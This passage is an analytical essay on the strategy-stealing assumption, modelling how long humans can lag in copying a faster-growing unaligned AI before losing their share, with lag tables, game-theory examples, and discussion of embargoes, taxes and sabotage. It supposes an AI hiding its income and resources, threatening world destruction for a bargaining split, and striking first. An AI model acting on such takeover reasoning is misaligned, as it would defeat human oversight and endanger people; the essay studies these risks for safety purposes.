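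The lead may not have to last long. A government that can secure its position for ten years might use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In the ten-year boom, the follower is half the leader's size for nine years, which might be long enough for the leader to begin this process.

However, a leader with twice its rival's output probably could not impose a constitution on it, because a rival whose technology is only a year behind could defend itself. MacAskill's dominant power needs a much larger advantage, such as the 4,096-fold one that a year's lag produces when output doubles every month. A smaller advantage could still become permanent if defence were much easier than attack, because the follower would be safe but unable to win back what the leader had claimed.

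*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that it would be technically feasible for institutions run by AGI to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. That anyone would do this is a further assumption, which MacAskill supports by citing the many rulers who have purged their opponents. Their purges show that the wish to entrench their rule is common, but most of their regimes are gone. MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen, though he expects events this century to determine about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be.

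Robin Hanson doubts that any lock-in would last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. If he is right, the follower's loss isn't strictly permanent, but most of what people hope to influence would be settled before then.

### Claims on space

The largest unclaimed resources are in space. Davidson gives the example of a United States that has reached 90% of world output through a technological lead. If it did nothing more, other countries would catch up once technology reached its limits. If it claimed the solar system's resources in proportion to its output before then, it would keep 90% of them. He is unsure whether claims would stay proportional to output. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the resources, or it might get more than 90% by being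 first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise warns that a temporary technological advantage could become "permanent material superiority" without any military action.

MacAskill considers several ways of dividing resources beyond the solar system. Groups might keep whatever they reach first, buy star systems at auction, or follow some agreed principle. If star systems were easy to defend, the first division would strongly influence the final one, even with later trade and gifts. This division could come early, since he estimates that launching small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light towards every star system in the galaxy, and towards every other galaxy, would use only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

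Christiano's point that a delay of decades hardly matters in space applies only to the total resources within reach. If the relevant timescale is a billion years, a 30-year delay reduces that total by about three parts in 100 million, provided everything is still there when the delayed group arrives.

How the stars are divided depends on who is late. Suppose two groups are equal except that one can launch its spacecraft a year before the other, and all the spacecraft travel at the same speed. The leader's spacecraft arrive at every star a year earlier. If groups keep what they reach first, the leader gets everything, even though a year is negligible on a journey of a million years. If they auction the stars while the leader is twice as rich, and each spends the same fraction of its wealth, the follower gets a third. If they agree to divide the stars equally, the follower gets half. The two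 groups' combined total is practically the same in all three cases.

Christiano's point does mean that two groups could spend 30 years negotiating such an agreement before either launched anything and lose almost none of what they were dividing. The follower would gladly wait, since its output might recover in the meantime, but the leader would have a reason to launch at once.

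## How much delay the strategy-stealing assumption can tolerate

A group that can't count on recovering lost share has to keep its lag short. How short depends on the doubling time and the group's starting share. A rival that starts level with the leader and falls three doublings behind keeps 11% of their combined total. If people start with 99% of the world's resources and fall three doublings behind an AI, they keep 92.5%.

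### The longest lag for a given loss

A follower's relative size is 2^(−L/T). To lose no more than a fraction e of it, the follower needs a lag of at most

L = T × log₂(1/(1 − e)).

| Largest acceptable loss | Lag in doublings | Doubling every 25 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 4.3 months | 5.3 days | 11 hours |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.8 years | 55 days | 4.6 days |
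| 25% | 0.42 | 10 years | 5 months | 13 days |
| 50% | 1 | 25 years | 1 year | 1 month |

At today's rate of economic growth, a follower can take almost four years to copy everything and still lose only a tenth of its relative size. If output doubles every year, a delay of 55 days causes the same loss. All five open-weight models in Raschka's release-day comparison were more than 55 days behind, although he measured benchmark scores rather than output.

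The limits are looser if the follower lacks only part of what makes the leader grow. If the uncopied strategy raises the growth rate from g₀ to g, the longest lag is

L = ln(1/(1 − e))/(g − g₀).

If an economy already doubles every year and the new strategy raises its growth rate by a tenth, the follower loses a tenth of its relative size in 18 months rather than 55 days.

### Ninety-nine to one

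In Christiano's example, humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans follow the AI's growth path with a lag of L, and growth lasts at least that long, their share settles at

99/(99 + 2^(L/T)).

| Lag in doublings | Humans' resources relative to the AI's | Humans' share | Share of a follower that started equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 times | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 50 times | 98% | 33% |
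| 3 | 12 times | 92.5% | 11% |
| 5 | 3 times | 76% | 3% |
| 6.6 | equal | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | a tenth | 9% | 0.1% |

Each doubling time of lag halves both followers relative to the leader. The follower that started equal falls behind as soon as there is any lag, but the AI has to gain 6.6 doublings on the humans to draw level with them. That takes a lag of 166 years if output doubles every 25 years, 6.6 years if it doubles every year, and 6.6 months if it doubles every month.

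The humans' share is a poor warning signal because it falls slowly at first. After three doublings, they have lost fewer than seven percentage points but have used up almost half of their margin. They lose more than 40 points over the next three and a half doublings.

A smaller human majority can tolerate much less delay. Humans who start with a 90% share fall to half after a delay of 3.2 doublings in output. Those who start with 60% fall to half after 0.6 doublings, or seven months if output doubles yearly. Each halving of the AI's initial share lets humans tolerate roughly one more doubling of delay.

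Here too, shares shift only because one side grows faster than the other. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's assumption, describes two investment funds, one that triples its money every year and one that doubles it. The faster fund eventually owns nearly everything. But if it starts with 1% of the combined money, it needs more than 11 years to catch up, and if its rival copies its methods after two years, the rival keeps 97.8% of the total.

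A lag of six months would therefore be harmless to a 99% majority for most of an acceleration. If output doubled every year, the humans would still have 98.6%. They would lose their majority only if the doubling time fell below about four weeks and stayed there for six months. With a doubling time of two weeks, which Davidson thinks possible at the limits of technology, the same lag would span 13 doublings and leave them with about 1%.

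Humans as a whole can keep most of their share without everyone keeping up. Suppose a tenth of the humans' resources grow as fast as the AI's from the first day, while the rest are ten doublings late. Humans then end up with 91% of all resources, rather than the 9% they would have if all their resources were ten doublings late, but 99% of what they hold belongs to the group that kept up. The strategy-stealing assumption can therefore hold for humanity as a whole even if most people lose nearly all their influence.

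### Keeping 99%, a majority or the power to intervene

The tolerable delay depends on how much the humans need to keep. Keeping exactly 99% allows no delay. The table gives the longest lag for some looser standards.

| Standard | Lag in doublings | Doubling every 25 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 98.9% | 0.14 | 3.5 years | 51 days | 4 days |
| Keep 98% | 1 | 25 years | 1 year | 1 month |
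| Keep ten times the AI's resources | 3.3 | 83 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| Keep a majority | 6.6 | 166 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |

If the value of the future is proportional to the share that people control, a lag of one doubling reduces that value by only about 1%. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats value as proportional in this way, and describes losing half of humanity's power as half as good as keeping it all, but not as an existential catastrophe.

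There may be a limit to how much delay is tolerable if the two sides can fight. People who want to be able to stop the AI by force need some margin of superiority, and they lose that margin before they lose their majority. The tenfold figure in the table is only an illustration. Nobody knows how large the margin would have to be, and it would depend on whether the weapons of the time favoured attack or defence.

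### A strategy that exists and a strategy someone copies

So far the humans have been copying the AI, but the strategy-stealing assumption requires less than that, as its origin in game theory shows. In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones and try to get five in a row, and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

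The first player in this argument never watches what the second player does. One of Christiano's commenters objected to the assumption because a player who copied an opponent's moves would always be one move behind. The reply is that the assumption requires only that humans have an equally good strategy, however they find it.

Taylor's theorem in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* requires more, because it constructs the humans' policy from the AI's. But if the players agree on the odds of the unknown fact in her game and choose from a finite list of actions, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives the humans a single policy that secures their 99% against anything the AI might do. They can work out this policy without seeing the AI's plan, as someone playing rock-paper-scissors can break even on average by choosing at random.

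Neither theorem includes the time needed to find the policy. According to *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a group needs less skill the more it knows about a rival's strategy. A hedge fund without good engineers could copy a competitor's trading model if it had the code and the data, while one with excellent engineers might need only the instruction to make as much money as possible.

Humans who find an equally good strategy on their own may lose no time, unless their AI became capable later than their rival's or their machines take longer to build. Time spent deciding what they ultimately want does not count as a lag, because the aligned AI Christiano describes can gain influence for its users first and ask them later how to use that influence.

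Wei Dai doubted that an AI could do this while its users kept control of the planning. Christiano replied that if the users expect the resources others are gathering to be more useful than their own, their AI can gather those instead. Wei Dai answered that knowing which resources are more useful may not be enough. Someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can see that the opponent is taking better positions, but can't do the same without handing every decision to a machine. Users who trusted their AI completely could hand over those decisions, but other users would want to check each one.

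A large majority can tolerate a good deal of delay from checking. If output doubles monthly, waiting one day for human approval reduces a follower's relative size by about 2%, and twenty such waits in a row reduce it by 37%. Humans who began with a 99% share would still have 98.4%.

Making an AI safe might also make it permanently less productive. This is a different problem because the humans never reach the AI's speed. If they grow at 95% of its rate, they fall one doubling behind for every 20 it completes. Growing from the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the sun's entire output takes 30 doublings, over which they would lose one and a half doublings and keep 97%. At 80% of its rate, they would lose six doublings and keep 61%.

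### Strategies that end the contest

A decisive first strike leaves the other side no time to copy it. The same commenter imagined a duel between two cowboys, one of whom plans to copy the other's strategy but discovers too late that it is to shoot first. Similarly, a small group with an unstoppable weapon could eliminate a majority that would otherwise have outgrown the group.

In principle the majority could also attack first, with overwhelming force, but it would have to know that the AI was a threat, and an AI with 1% of the world's resources can hide much more easily than everyone else can. Christiano also accepts that the two sides are not equally vulnerable. An engineered plague would kill people but not machines, though he adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be either more or less fragile.

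Another reply comes from nuclear strategy. In a podcast interview by Luisa Rodriguez, the guests, including Winter-Levy, argue that the stakes would be unchanged even if AI gave a country a 95% effective first strike. Against 1,000 warheads, such a strike would leave 50, enough to destroy dozens of cities. They concede that very fast progress could open dangerous periods before the other side had adapted. However, their argument is about countries. An unaligned AI has no cities, so retaliation would deter it only if the data centres and power stations it relies on were threatened.

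The duelling commenter guessed that a hostile group with as little as 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory, because present technology favours attack so heavily. The commenter gave no calculation for this figure. If it is right, the speed of copying would not matter in Christiano's example, because the AI starts with 1%, four times what it needs. Delay would matter only for an AI that started with less than 0.25%. An AI that started with 0.01%, for example, would reach 0.25% if humans were 4.6 doublings late in copying it.

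### Conflicts in which both sides can lose

Taylor's game has a fixed total to share out. Wei Dai objects that real conflicts don't, and gives an example in which a cautious player does badly even with no delay.

The cautious player values winning at 3, a win for the other side at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. The reckless player values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player moves first, then the reckless one. Each may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

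If the reckless player gets a turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the reckless player will press. The cautious player can foresee this and compares three options:

- passing, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2;
- pressing, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8;
- surrendering, which is worth 2.

The cautious player therefore surrenders, even though it has the same button and moves first. A player who cares about avoiding disaster can't copy the advantage that comes from being willing to risk it.

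The result depends on how much the cautious player values a win for the other side. Surrender is the best choice only if that win is worth more than 60% as much to the cautious player as its own. That could easily be true between two human factions, but a universe of paperclips would be worth almost nothing to people. If the cautious player values the other side's win at 0 instead of 2, it presses at once and the reckless player never gets a turn, so a delay of one turn decides the outcome.

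Threats can work against a majority too. In Christiano's example, a group with 1% threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. If the majority gives in, its share falls from 99% to 50%, the same loss it would suffer from copying 6.6 doublings late.

Wei Dai also argues that racing to colonise space could waste much of the prize. In a simple model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each does best by spending half of what they have on the competition, which leaves them with 1.5 galaxies in total instead of two. Their shares remain equal, so this example damages the assumption less than the button does. It may overstate the waste if MacAskill is right that sending small spacecraft everywhere would take only hours of the sun's output.

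Defenders of the assumption reply that once people have solved alignment, the long-run contest is mostly for a fixed stock of resources. That seems true of dividing up the stars, but threats remain a problem, because a side that can credibly threaten a ruinous war has a bargaining advantage even if no war happens.

### Forbidding or taxing a strategy

A majority doesn't have to match a strategy that it can prevent others from using. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would probably have to buy chips, electricity and minerals from others, who could refuse to sell. Kokotajlo's claim about small nations, in the comments on the Forethought essay, assumed that there would be no attack and no very strong embargo.

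In Davidson's equation, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an isolated AI with 1% of world output would grow at 1/99 of the rate of everyone else combined. To keep up, it would need a strategy that got 99 times as much growth from each unit of output. Small countries avoid this disadvantage by trading and copying, but an embargo would restrict both. Partial embargoes already exist, such as the export controls that the United States and its allies place on AI chips. In the Forethought essay, Davidson suggests that extending these controls is the most likely way for one bloc to outgrow another.

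A tax could protect the majority even if it never copied the strategy. If the humans take 60% of everything the AI earns and save the proceeds, they receive 60% of all the new wealth it creates, so their share can't fall below 60% even if nothing else they own grows. Any rate above 50% preserves their majority. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could easily tax AI wages at more than 50%, but its argument mostly concerns AI that isn't seeking power. An unaligned AI would have a strong incentive to hide its income, and humans could collect the tax only while they were strong enough to enforce it.

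### Whether stopping is subject to the same clock

The AI keeps growing until a ban, a tax or an attack takes effect. If stopping it requires ten times its resources, humans who start with 99 times as much must notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out before the AI has doubled 3.3 times. A six-month response is fast enough if the AI doubles every year, because humans still have 70 times its resources when they act. If it doubles every month, they have only one and a half times its resources by then, which is too little to stop it.

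It is uncertain whether they would notice in time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think tank's analysis of competition over superintelligent AI, suggests that if China wanted to stop an American project, a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give it time to detect the takeoff and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough might not. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that people can deal with a slow loss of control as it unfolds, but may recognise a takeover only when it is too late. It predicts that coordination will be fairly easy because only a few governments and companies lead in AI.

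Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from such projects by threatening to sabotage them. They compare this to nuclear deterrence. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack crosses an obvious line and the victim can see the missiles coming in time to react. AI research has no equivalent of a missile launch. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as a line that states should not cross, and expects it to take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and intervene.

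The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that line comes too late. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the step from acceptable uses of AI to a decisive advantage could be so short that no government could monitor closely enough or respond fast enough. Developers could also approach the line so gradually that no single advance justified an attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less.

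Sabotage may also achieve too little. Destroying half of an AI's hardware sets it back by one doubling of capacity. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Losing 11% of its hardware would set an AI back by 0.17 doublings, which is two months if its capacity doubles yearly and five days if it doubles monthly. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but never stopped them. A slowdown still helps, because halving an AI's growth rate doubles the time others have to copy it or stop it.

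Stopping has the advantage that it can begin earlier than copying. Nobody can copy a strategy until someone has found it, but governments can already restrict the resources it would need. MIRI recommends restricting advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than research. Most of the slow negotiation and inspection could then happen before the AI started to grow.

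MIRI acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. It would also hold back the aligned AI that people would need to match a rival's strategy. If someone secretly broke the rules and succeeded, everyone else would have more catching up to do.
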